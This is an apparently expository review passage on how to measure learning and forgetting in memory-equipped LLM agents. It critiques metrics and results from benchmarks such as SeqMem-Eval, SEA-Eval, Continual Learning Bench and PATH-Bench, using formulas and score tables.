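Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is One Score Enough?* that a single overall score hides important failures of memory. Their framework, SeqMem-Eval, measures the agent's average accuracy over the stream, which they call online accuracy. They also periodically test the agent on held-out tasks, which never enter its memory, and retest it on earlier ones. They applied the framework to the models Qwen3-8B and MiniMax-M2.7, with several memory methods and six sets of tasks.

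One of these methods, G-Memory, links past tasks and the lessons drawn from them in a graph. On APIBench, where the agent writes one or two lines of code to call a suitable machine-learning model, G-Memory raised Qwen3-8B's online accuracy from 64.5% to 80.8%. But on 120 held-out tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 67.5% with G-Memory and 67.8% without memory. Online accuracy alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of how much the agent had improved at this kind of work.

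The explanation is not obvious, because the agent had not seen the tasks in the stream before either. It may have benefited from seeing similar tasks just before each one in the stream, which did not happen with the held-out tasks. Dong and colleagues also drew the held-out tasks from APIBench's training data and the stream from its test set, so the two sets may differ in other ways.

Some of the other large gains came from retries. Dong and colleagues adapted the rule-writing method ExpeL and gave the agent up to three attempts per task. On multiple-choice engineering questions, this raised Qwen3-8B's online accuracy from 50.3% to 67.2%. With only one attempt per question, the same method reached 53.6%, so most of the apparent benefit of memory disappeared.

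### Retesting earlier tasks

To measure what happens to earlier tasks, Dong and colleagues retest each one after $t$ further updates to the memory. Let $s_k(n)$ be 1 if the agent solves task $k$ after $n$ further updates and 0 if it fails, so that $s_k(0)$ is its starting score. For a stream of $T$ tasks, their two measures are

$$\text{BWT}(t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\bigl(s_k(t)-s_k(0)\bigr)$$

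$$F(t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\Bigl(\max_{0\le n\le t}s_k(n)-s_k(t)\Bigr)$$

Here $\text{BWT}(t)$ is backward transfer and $F(t)$ is forgetting. If an agent fails a question, solves it on a retest and later fails it again, its backward transfer on that question is 0 but its forgetting is 1. Gains on some questions can also cancel losses on others in backward transfer, but not in forgetting.

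This backward transfer differs from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's, which measures change from the score after the network has learned a task. Dong and colleagues treat $\text{BWT}(1)$ as the effect of the update that a task itself produces, so they must measure change from the agent's attempt before that update. A positive result can therefore come from the agent remembering the question and the feedback, even if later tasks didn't help. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) notes that benchmarks vary considerably in how they measure forgetting and transfer, which makes their numbers hard to compare.

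Even with this generous starting point, $\text{BWT}(1)$ was often below 5 points and sometimes negative, so an agent that had just received feedback on a question was often barely more likely to get it right when asked again.

Forgetting generally increased with $t$, which Dong and colleagues take as evidence that new material interferes with old. Chance would also produce some of this increase. Suppose an agent always has a 50% chance of solving a question, whatever is in its memory. If it takes one early test and one late test, it will pass and then fail a quarter of the time, so its average forgetting is 0.25. With three early tests, it is more likely to have passed at least once, and the average rises to 0.44. Qwen3-8B ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some randomness is likely. Testing an agent without memory the same number of times would show how much of the measured forgetting comes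 from chance.

Exact measurement would also require retesting every earlier question after every step, which would take more than 380,000 answers for the stream of 873 engineering questions. Dong and colleagues instead retest at a few chosen distances and use the best of those results as the maximum. This method can miss a brief success between two tests, so it tends to underestimate forgetting, while randomness tends to inflate the estimate.

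Dong and colleagues also report a peak-to-end drop, the difference between the highest running average during the stream and the final one. The largest drop, 48.6 points, occurred on the ALFWorld household tasks, when Qwen3-8B used a method that saves workflows from successful attempts. The model solved every task up to its peak and finished with an average of 51.4%. Dong and colleagues describe this as severe degradation, but the same model without memory averaged 52.9% on these tasks, so the early tasks may have been easier. Their table of drops omits the agent without memory, whose drop would show whether the decline came from the memory method or the task order.

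### Counting tokens in SEA-Eval

When agents already solve nearly every task, their success rate can barely rise, but they may still learn to do the work with fewer tokens. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts tokens as well as successes. Its 32 tasks involve either websites or the files and programs on a computer. In one type of sequence, the agent does the same task three times, followed by two variants with different details, such as another search target. In another, three unrelated tasks come between the first attempt and a repeat or variant.

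The table shows the average number of tokens, in thousands, for the 12 easy tasks in sequences of the first type. Four of the harnesses ran Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex ran GPT-5.5.

| Harness | First run | Second run | Third run | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 79 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,059 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |
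| Hermes | 356 | 271 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 94 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 116 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw each made 60 attempts, in twelve sequences of five runs, and their success counts differed by only one. On the third repeat, though, OpenClaw used more than 17 times as many tokens as GenericAgent, whose token use had fallen by 68% since its first run. On the two variants, GenericAgent's token use was still 52% and 30% below its first-run level, so at least part of what it learned carried over.

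Jiang and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw was not really learning, because its median change in token use over the three repeats was close to zero. However, its average token use fell by 41%, which could happen if it improved greatly on a few tasks and hardly at all on the rest. They also report that OpenClaw sometimes memorised the answer to a repeated task, which would produce this pattern. After three unrelated tasks, OpenClaw typically used 13% fewer tokens on an exact repeat but 22% more on a variant. GenericAgent typically used 35% fewer on an exact repeat and 29% fewer on a variant.

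The comparison between harnesses is not entirely fair. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of OpenClaw's token use to its failure to compress prompts, which reflects its design rather than its learning. They imposed a 15-minute limit only on Hermes, Claude Code and Codex, and this affected success rates. Claude Code and Codex also reuse cached text, so part of their apparent token savings comes from their method of counting tokens. Several of the researchers also helped write the paper that introduced GenericAgent. Comparing each harness with its own first run avoids some of these problems, but memorised answers still tend to look like efficient work.

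The paper also measures stability, which depends on how much an agent's token use changes but not on whether it rises or falls. GenericAgent scored lowest of the five, which Jiang and colleagues link to a 19% change in its token use. That change was a reduction, so the formula penalised the agent for improving.

### Lost, or kept but not found

Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent's token use can stay high either because it never drew a reusable lesson from its experience or because it stored a good lesson and failed to retrieve it. The token-use curve looks the same in both cases, and a falling score in the accuracy matrix is just as ambiguous. The survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) notes that even a correct answer does not prove that the agent used its memory, because the model may have already known the answer or found it in the current task.

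*MemFail* (2026) gives an example of a failed search. A memory system has learned that Amara writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the system retrieves notes that she does so on "certain visits to places", and the model answers "maybe". The store contains enough information to answer "no". A test that scores only the answer would give the same result if the system had deleted the hometown condition.

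Some researchers try to locate the failure by examining what the system retrieved. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), a language model judges whether each retrieved record is relevant, and whether the answer is better or worse than one given without memory. A wrong answer despite a relevant record counts as a failure to use the record. If the system did not supply enough information, the error counts as a retrieval failure, which can include cases where the system never stored the fact.

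Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, distinguished failures in searching memory from failures in writing it. They wrote 48 artificial histories with random codes as answers, so that a model could not know them from its training. When a system did worse than it should, they gave the model first the correct item from the memory store, and then the original event. If the stored item fixed the answer, the search was at fault. If only the original event fixed it, the system had lost the information when it wrote the memory.

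The cause of the shortfall in accuracy depended on the kind of memory. With notes written by a model, 80% of the shortfall came from information lost during writing. With retrieved pieces of the original text, 81% came from failed searches. Goyal and Ray used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger model might write better notes. They also tried to repair notes passed from one model to another. Rewriting the notes from the store alone restored 90% of the accuracy that the new model achieved with its own notes in none of the 48 cases. With the original history, the repair reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction of transfer.

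For skills and general rules, there may be no single fact to put back, but researchers can still inspect what the memory store contains. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) notes that none of the agent-memory benchmarks it reviews does this directly. Dong and colleagues did so for one engineering question about steam condensing in a pipe, using a version of ExpeL that keeps at most 20 rules. Early in the stream, the memory held several rules about heat, and Qwen3-8B usually answered correctly. After the stream moved on to electrical engineering, new rules replaced them. Once the last heat rule was gone, the model got the question wrong at all four remaining checkpoints. The search for similar past examples still worked well, with similarity scores rising from 0.678 to 0.753, so Dong and colleagues attribute the errors to the overwritten rules. However, their explanation does not account for the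 model's wrong answer at the second checkpoint, when its memory held six rules about heat, more than at any other time.

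## How can learning be told apart from ability the model already had?

In one part of Continual Learning Bench, an agent plays 120 hands of two-player poker against opponents with fixed habits. With its full history in the context window, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) won 340 big blinds, the usual unit for poker winnings, and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) won 96. Sonnet's higher total mostly reflects better play from the start rather than learning. When Asawa and colleagues wiped its memory before every hand, it still won about 317 big blinds, and the difference of 23 is little more than the normal variation between runs.

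Measures of retention do not distinguish learning from ability the model already had. An agent that solves every task at every test has perfect average accuracy and no forgetting, even if it never uses its memory. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Parth Asawa, who leads the project, gives the hypothetical case of a GPT-7 that is smarter than GPT-6 but no better at learning. It would still earn more over a sequence of tasks.

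Stringing together questions from existing tests doesn't separate learning from existing ability either. Asawa and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition, where solving the first problem barely helps with the second. If memory made no difference there, nobody could tell whether the agent had failed to learn or had nothing to learn.

### Three conditions for a test of learning

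Researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the company Snorkel AI therefore built new task streams for the benchmark, which they released in June 2026. They admit a stream only if it meets three conditions. First, it must have headroom, meaning that an agent starts well below the maximum score because it lacks knowledge that training could not have given it. Otherwise a stronger model could close the gap without learning anything. Second, the tasks must share a hidden structure, such as a database's layout or an opponent's habits, that the agent isn't told but can work out. Third, the environment must provide usable feedback, such as error messages or failed tests, so that the agent can learn something from early tasks about later ones.

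Two of the researchers check each proposed stream, and two or three experts in the field then review it. The experts judge whether the work is realistic, whether knowledge from early steps is useful later, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. They spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review. Their approval is an informed opinion rather than a measurement of whether a person could learn from the stream. In late November 2026, the leaderboard of Asawa and colleagues still listed human scores for some streams as work in progress.

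The first release has 301 tasks in six domains.

| Domain | Length | What the agent can learn | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the true set of channels |
| Software | 19 issues in two Python projects | Where the relevant code and tests are | A correct fix in few steps |
| Disease studies | 20 datasets from five studies | What drives survival, although each study records different variables | Better survival estimates than a flat average |
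| Database | 40 questions | How the tables are organised | A correct answer after few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | The habits of three kinds of opponent | Winnings |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and price effects in three furniture shops | An accurate five-year forecast |

Some streams meet the conditions better than others. In the disease studies, the agent never sees its score, so it can improve only by noticing how the datasets relate to each other. The software issues come from tablib and tenacity, two public projects that a model may have seen in training. GPT-5.4 with no memory already earned about half the maximum reward on these issues.

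### Forty questions and a migration

The database stream is a clearer case. It covers 50,000 products in each of three groups: office products, electronics and musical instruments. Besides the obscure names and mixed price units, the researchers gave each group slightly different tables. Electronics has no table of product attributes and musical instruments has no table of categories, so a query that works for one group may fail for another. They also added decoys, such as an out-of-date average rating that exists for only 30% of office products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each of the 40 questions.

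In the migration after question 20, the researchers add a new column of electronics prices but leave the old one in place, so an old query still runs and returns a plausible but outdated answer. They split the dates of musical-instrument reviews into year and month, and delete 30% of the original dates. They also rename that group's attributes table, remove some of its rows and create a replacement. For office products, they add a new column for verified purchases but fill in only 70% of it. An agent will make mistakes if it trusts all its old notes or assumes the newest column is always best.

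Asawa and colleagues tell the agent that a migration has happened, although *Grounding Agent Memory* describes it as unannounced. The agent also finds out when its answers are wrong. It then has to work out which of its notes still hold.

### Gain and normalised gain

To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system with and without its accumulated state. The gain on task $t$ is the difference in reward:

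$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

A hard question lowers both rewards, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The six domains use different units, however, and a system that starts near the maximum has little room to improve. The researchers therefore divide the average gain by the room available, which gives the normalised gain:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

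Suppose an agent averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0. Its normalised gain is

$$\frac{0.55-0.40}{1.0-0.40} = 0.25$$

An agent that improves from 0.80 to 0.85 also gets 0.25, because it has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Gains can't exceed 1, but losses have no such limit. An agent that falls from 0.80 to 0.40 gets −2, which is enough to cancel large gains in several other domains.

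Normalised reward uses the same formula but replaces the system's own stateless score with a fixed baseline, the stateless score of GPT-5.4. If that baseline were 0.50, the agent that reached 0.55 would have a normalised reward of only 0.10. A fixed baseline lets researchers compare the final performance of different systems, and the scores don't change when new systems join the leaderboard. Measuring each system's reward from its own starting point would make systems with a weak start look better.

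Asawa and colleagues also split normalised gain into stability and plasticity. They divide each stream into variants, which are blocks of tasks under the same conditions. Stability is the part of the gain from the first task in each variant, when the agent can rely only on what it learned before. Plasticity is the part from all the other tasks. If $f_B$ is the share of tasks that come first in a variant, and $\bar g_B$ and $\bar g_W$ are the average gains on the first tasks and the rest, then

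$$\hat g = \frac{f_B\,\bar g_B}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{stateless}}} + \frac{(1-f_B)\,\bar g_W}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

In the example above, suppose a tenth of the tasks come first in a variant and have an average gain of 0.06, while the rest average 0.16. Stability is then 0.01 and plasticity is 0.24, which add up to 0.25.

When variants are long, stability depends on very few tasks. If the database stream has one variant before the migration and one after, only questions 1 and 21 count toward it, and at question 1 the agent has no experience to reuse. Stability also differs from retention in the usual sense, because it tests whether knowledge helps under new conditions. Poker comes closer to testing retention, since the first opponent returns at hand 51 and the second at hand 96.

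### The scores from June 2026

The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and memory. In the notepad systems, the model edits its own notes. ACE updates a written playbook after every task. Claude Code and Codex shorten the conversation when it gets too long. Each system went through each stream five times, except Codex, which has no confidence intervals. The table shows averages over the six domains, with 95% confidence intervals, and the cost of one run through all six.

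| System | Model | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
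| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

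Sonnet 4.6 with its full history gained the most, 25.4%, while ACE cost the most and gained 8.6%. On the database stream, ACE cost almost nine times as much as full history with the same model and gained less than a third as much.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. This is less certain for Mem0, whose gain with GPT-5.4 was almost the same as full history's. Its reward was lower, but the confidence intervals overlap. Larger or more expensive models did not always learn better, since Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash.

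By late November 2026, the averages on Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard had changed slightly, with Sonnet with full history and Claude Code tied for the highest gain at 24.1%. The leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems.

### Keeping observations and working out rules

The averages hide large differences between domains. Applying the formula to the total rewards in each domain gives these normalised gains, in per cent:

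| Domain | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Full history, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 71 | 65 | 57 | 42 | 13 |
| Database | 25 | 44 | 24 | 36 | 7 |
| Radio spectrum | 24 | 35 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Software | 23 | 6 | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Disease studies | 7 | −13 | −2 | −3 | 13 |
| Poker | 3 | 7 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

Nearly half of Sonnet's average gain comes from the 12 sales forecasts. In that stream, the agent sees one shop's sales for one year at a time, and the supplied files no longer include the older data. An agent that saves the data can fit its forecast to several years and shops, while a stateless agent has only one year of one shop's sales. In the radio stream, simply keeping a list of the channels seen so far also helps a great deal.

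Gains were smallest in poker and the disease studies, where the agent has to infer a rule from its observations as well as keep them. In poker, five of the 12 systems won less with memory than without. Sonnet with a notepad did worst, falling from about 317 big blinds to 115. In the disease studies, seven systems had negative gains. Asawa and colleagues also describe Sonnet's gain on software as minimal, but as a share of the room for improvement, it was close to its gain on the database.

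In one example from the disease studies, an agent failed to use what it had already seen. Earlier studies had included variables such as family history and cognitive test scores. The fifteenth dataset didn't include them, so the agent decided that the patient groups defined by those variables "don't apply here". It gave 28 of the 36 groups the same survival estimates and earned almost no reward.

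### Holding on to early mistakes

Agents also kept beliefs that later evidence contradicted. In the interview with Snorkel AI, Asawa describes models that settled on a wrong pattern early and kept using it after feedback that their answers were wrong. In the database stream, the models struggled to update what they knew about the tables even after the researchers told them about the migration.

The opposite mistake occurred in the sales stream, where an agent reacted too strongly to its latest score. After scoring 0.945, it decided that it had overestimated sales of king-size bed frames in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next score, 0.936, it switched to forecasting growth of about 16% a year. The score covers 75 forecasts and does not show which were too high or too low, so it did not support the agent's conclusions about this one product.

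Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, measured how often stored knowledge lowers an agent's scores. They ran four memory systems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the database, disease and software streams. They then removed one stored claim at a time and compared the agent's scores on later tasks with and without it. Between 12% and 33% of the claims lowered scores, with the lowest rates for Mem0.

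Their remedy is to decide when an agent can use a claim by how well the evidence supports it. The agent can immediately use a fact it has observed, such as where a table lists prices, but the system holds back a general rule inferred from one question until later tasks support it. On the database stream, this raised one memory system's score from 0.147 to 0.192 and another's from 0.158 to 0.224. On the disease studies, both systems improved slightly but still scored below zero. These results, from October 2026, suggest that some of the failures come from accepting claims too early.

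### Newer models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported a test with Slay the Spire, a deck-building game. Letting the models save notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times more than it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Like gain, this comparison measures the benefit of memory, but the ratio alone doesn't show how large either improvement was.

Anthropic also used the database stream that month to compare Fable 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. All three could save notes in a shared file system, according to besthub.dev's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5*, which summarises a post on the test. Sonnet mostly recorded failures and guesses, and rarely consulted them. Opus recorded uncertainties, such as whether prices were in cents, but verified only 7% to 33% of what it needed to check. besthub.dev's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough*,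 a summary of the same post, reports that Fable verified up to 73%, or 22 of 30 checks, and turned what it had verified into general rules.

Snorkel AI reports that Fable outperformed the other two models but gives no gain score. The verification figures show that Fable kept better notes, which is a plausible reason for its lead. Part of the lead may also come from Fable already being better at writing queries, and only a comparison with its own stateless run would show how much.

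*Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores for newer models with and without memory, on tests that mix the six streams with 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank. Claude Opus 5 had a normalised reward of 0.178 with no memory, almost twice the 0.092 that Opus 4.7 reached with a full shared history. Opus 5's higher reward does not show that it learned more, because it scored slightly lower, 0.169, when given the shared history. GPT-5.6 Sol improved with the shared history, from 0.130 to 0.168.

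Full history had worked well when each domain had its own stream, but here it filled the context window with unrelated work. Philip and colleagues then had a language model sort the tasks into separate memories and choose a type of memory for each. This raised Opus 5's score to 0.401 and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 0.464, so both models could benefit from experience when the harness supplied the relevant part.

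Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers* benchmark (EBR-bench) also provides evidence of progress. A model plays an obscure, card-based board game ten times, taking notes, and its score is the better of its last two games. Epoch AI compares this with a run of only two games, in which the model must try to score highly from the start. Both scores are the better of two games, so extra attempts alone don't explain the difference. In July 2026, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, practice had helped Claude Opus 5.5 reach 5 more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting, and other leading models 2 to 3 more.

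### How much depends on the stateless run

A system can have a large gain because it starts badly. With full history, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.6 both earned about 15 of the 40 available points on the database stream. Flash gained 11.5 points and Sonnet 8.5, because Flash had earned only 3.5 without memory and Sonnet 6.5. The effect was more extreme in the disease studies, where Sonnet with a notepad had the lowest reward of the 12 systems but the largest gain, because its stateless run was even worse. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend considering gain, reward and cost together.

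The stateless scores are also less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. Asawa and colleagues repeated the stateful runs but ran each stateless baseline only once, because the order of tasks cannot affect it, though its score can still vary by chance. In the disease studies, GPT-5.4's total stateless reward ranged from 0.38 to 1.38 across harnesses. Some of that difference may come from the harnesses themselves. The published margins of error are the same for reward and gain, so they leave out any uncertainty in the baseline. For GPT-5.4 with a notepad, the high baseline of 1.38 produced a normalised gain of −48% in this domain, which lowered its overall average by eight points.

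Reaching the maximum scores requires knowledge that no learner has at the start, so a normalised gain of 25% doesn't mean the agent learned only a quarter of what it could have. The poker maximum comes from a simulated expert who knows every opponent's strategy from the first hand. In the database stream, the maximum requires 40 correct answers without any exploratory queries. Even an ideal learner would need some early tasks to acquire that knowledge, and nobody has measured how well such a learner could do.

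The streams are short compared with months of work in a job. Asawa (2026) cautions in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that streams of moderate length may not reveal the limits of keeping the full history in context. Longer streams would show whether this approach still works when the history no longer fits in the context window, but they would cost more to run. Asawa expects that systems which update their weights will eventually learn more than those that only manage text. None of the 12 systems on the leaderboard updates its weights, so that prediction is untested on this benchmark.

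## How much do the order and relatedness of tasks change the result?

In a pilot study, *PATH-Bench* tested four agents on the same 50 LifelongAgentBench tasks in two different orders, running each order three times. The agents' ranking changed sharply between the two orders. Clin, an agent that writes down rules about cause and effect, had the highest average score in the first order and the lowest in the second. AWM, which saves workflows from past attempts, moved from second place to first. The paper gives ranks rather than scores, so the agents' scores may have been close.

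*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares methods on the same five learning episodes in three orders, with the same random seeds and final test. A different method ranked first in each order. Other researchers have found that order has only small effects. In *EASE* (2026), an agent with a skill library attempted 120 ALFWorld household tasks in six random orders, and its success rate stayed between 54.2% and 57.5%.

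Task order can matter because early results affect how the agent changes its memory, which affects later results. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) makes this point about a system that tracks how often each skill succeeds. Three successes and one failure give the same estimate in any order. But if the failure comes first, the agent may rewrite the skill at once, and the remaining tasks test a different skill. When the paper's experiment reordered 80 tasks, the number solved changed by only one. But the agent solved every task on two of the three test sets, so order had little room to matter there.

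Task order should hardly affect an agent without memory. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) confirms this for a system that predicts an agent's next steps. Across three task orders, the system's accuracy without memory varied by at most 1.6 points on any of six test sets. With one type of memory, its accuracy on ALFWorld ranged from 38.0% to 42.4%.

*PATH-Bench* calls this path dependence. Let $q$ be a task and $H$ the ordered history of tasks that the agent has worked through before it. The agent's expected score is

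$$P_q(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{score on } q \mid \text{agent after } H\right]$$

and performance is path-dependent if this changes with the content or order of $H$. The idea is older than language-model agents. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) cites Bell and Lawrence, who found in 2022 that reordering the same tasks can significantly change how much a neural network forgets.

### Histories built to help or to harm

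Comparing two arbitrary orders can reveal path dependence but not its cause. For its main experiment, *PATH-Bench* therefore built histories from tasks expected to help or harm a particular later task. It took 120 tasks from BigCodeBench, where a model writes a Python program in one go, and 120 from WildToolBench, where an agent handles four user requests in a row using tools. It left out tasks that strong models already solved or that offered little to learn.

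They then estimated whether each task helps each of the others. Testing this with a full agent would have cost too much, so they put one task in a model's prompt as a worked example and measured the effect on another. If $S(t_j \mid t_i)$ is the score on task $j$ with task $i$ as the example, and $S(t_j \mid \varnothing)$ is the score with no example, the gain is

$$M_{i,j} = S(t_j \mid t_i) - S(t_j \mid \varnothing)$$

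A model that solves task $j$ in two of five attempts without the example and four of five with it has a gain of 0.4. The gain can differ by direction, since a task about reading files might help with a task about summarising them but not the reverse.

Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.0, each voted positive, negative or neutral on every pair, according to the sign of the model's average gain over five runs. If at least two models agreed, their vote became the label. The researchers set aside pairs with one vote of each kind. On BigCodeBench, 86% of the 14,280 ordered pairs received a label, which is only 8 percentage points more than the 78% expected if the three models had voted at random.

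Many individual labels may therefore be wrong, but the labels as a whole are informative. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash three to twelve examples before each of 50 BigCodeBench tasks. Examples with positive labels raised its score by 8.8 to 13.7 points, and those with negative labels lowered it by 9.9 to 15.9. The paper describes no such check for WildToolBench.

Each test sequence repeatedly tests the agent on one task, the probe. The agent first attempts the probe with an empty memory, then completes five helpful warm-up tasks and attempts it again. It then works through 100 other tasks, with the probe returning every 6 to 12 tasks. In a helpful history, 70% of these 100 tasks have positive labels for the probe, while in a harmful history, 70% have negative labels. The remaining 30% are drawn at random from the other tasks. Attempts at the probe don't update the agent's memory,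 so the agent cannot improve on the probe by remembering it.

### Three measures from one probe

Let $p_1$ be the score on the first probe, $p_2$ the score on the second, and $n$ the number of times the probe appears. *PATH-Bench* calculates forward transfer, backward transfer and forgetting from the third probe onwards:

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=3}^{n}(p_i - p_1)$$

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=3}^{n}\max(0,\; p_i - p_2)$$

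$$\text{FGT} = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=3}^{n}\max(0,\; p_2 - p_i)$$

Forward transfer compares an agent's later scores with its cold-start score, while backward transfer and forgetting compare them with its score after the warm-up. Suppose an agent scores 40 from a cold start, 60 after the warm-up, and then 70, 50 and 60. Its forward transfer is 20, and its backward transfer and forgetting are both 3.3.

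This formula for backward transfer counts only improvements in score, and losses are counted separately as forgetting. Backward transfer therefore cannot fall below zero, unlike Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure. It is also not the opposite of forgetting, since random variation in the scores can raise both.

Subtracting forgetting from backward transfer gives the average change since the warm-up. The three published numbers therefore also reveal how much the warm-up itself helped:

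$$p_2 - p_1 = \text{FWT} - \text{BWT} + \text{FGT}$$

### Eight agents on BigCodeBench

All eight agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 50 sequences of each kind and five runs per sequence. In each table cell, the first number is for helpful histories and the second is for harmful ones. Average scores are percentages across every task in the sequence, and the other columns are in percentage points. The last column is calculated with the equation above.

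| Agent | What it keeps | Average score | Forward transfer | Forgetting | Gain from warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 70.18 / 67.67 | – | – | – |
| BGE-M3 RAG | Past attempts | 69.97 / 67.37 | 0.70 / 5.06 | 11.51 / 18.06 | 6.0 / 20.0 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Past attempts | 70.52 / 67.85 | 4.59 / 7.03 | 5.32 / 16.15 | −0.4 / 17.2 |
| Clin | Causal rules | 68.92 / 67.11 | 3.22 / 6.99 | 10.13 / 16.16 | 5.6 / 16.8 |
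| AWM | Workflows | 65.56 / 61.95 | −4.67 / −8.36 | 8.50 / 12.53 | −2.0 / −1.2 |
| SimpleMem | Compressed notes | 68.98 / 66.44 | 1.44 / 5.81 | 7.88 / 12.70 | −0.4 / 11.6 |
| MemRL | Attempts rated by usefulness | 71.02 / 68.89 | 0.77 / 5.35 | 9.00 / 10.61 | 3.6 / 8.0 |
| AutoSkill | Skills | 73.93 / 71.01 | 6.67 / 6.73 | 7.04 / 7.90 | 6.8 / 7.2 |
| SkillClaw | Skills | 70.75 / 69.46 | −1.89 / −4.74 | 7.99 / 11.10 | −0.4 / −1.2 |

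Every agent forgot more after harmful histories. HippoRAG-v2 had the largest increase in forgetting, from 5.32 points to 16.15. Yet six agents, including HippoRAG-v2, also had higher forward transfer after harmful histories. HippoRAG-v2's rose from 4.59 points to 7.03.

The last column shows that HippoRAG-v2 gained 17.2 points from the warm-up before harmful histories and nothing from the one before helpful histories, although both warm-ups consisted of five helpful tasks. The researchers sampled the two sets of sequences separately, so they probably used different probes. The agent lost most of its gain during the harmful histories but still ended above its cold start. The harmful tasks did lower its score, but the gap between 5.32 and 16.15 partly reflects the difference in warm-up gains.

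Memory often didn't help. Four of the eight agents had lower average scores than the model without memory in both conditions, and AWM was more than 4 points lower in each. On WildToolBench, HippoRAG-v2, AutoSkill and SkillClaw scored below the model without memory in both conditions, although all three had scored above it on BigCodeBench. Clin did best on WildToolBench, scoring 46.29% after helpful histories, compared with 42.80% for the model without memory.

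*PATH-Bench* attributes this reversal to the kind of task, saying that detailed examples suit single programs and general rules suit longer tool use. BGE-M3 RAG doesn't fit this explanation, because it retrieves whole past attempts but scored slightly below the model without memory on the programs and more than 2 points above it on tool use.

The difference between helpful and harmful histories also almost vanished on WildToolBench. Seven of the eight agents forgot slightly less after harmful histories than after helpful ones. Either the experience matters less on WildToolBench, or the labels from single examples do not predict what helps an agent there.

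### Switching paths and filtering memory

A second experiment avoids the problem of different probes by having the agent attempt the same BigCodeBench probe three times, with a block of five tasks between attempts. Each block is entirely helpful or entirely harmful. All eight agents improved after a helpful block. After a harmful one, Clin, MemRL, AutoSkill and SkillClaw still improved, while the other four got worse. BGE-M3 RAG lost the most, 14.7 points.

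The most recent block had the most influence. Seven of the eight agents recovered when a helpful block followed a harmful one, and five lost part of their earlier gain when the order was reversed. Much of the forgetting here therefore seems reversible, as one would expect if new records push useful ones out of the search results without deleting them.

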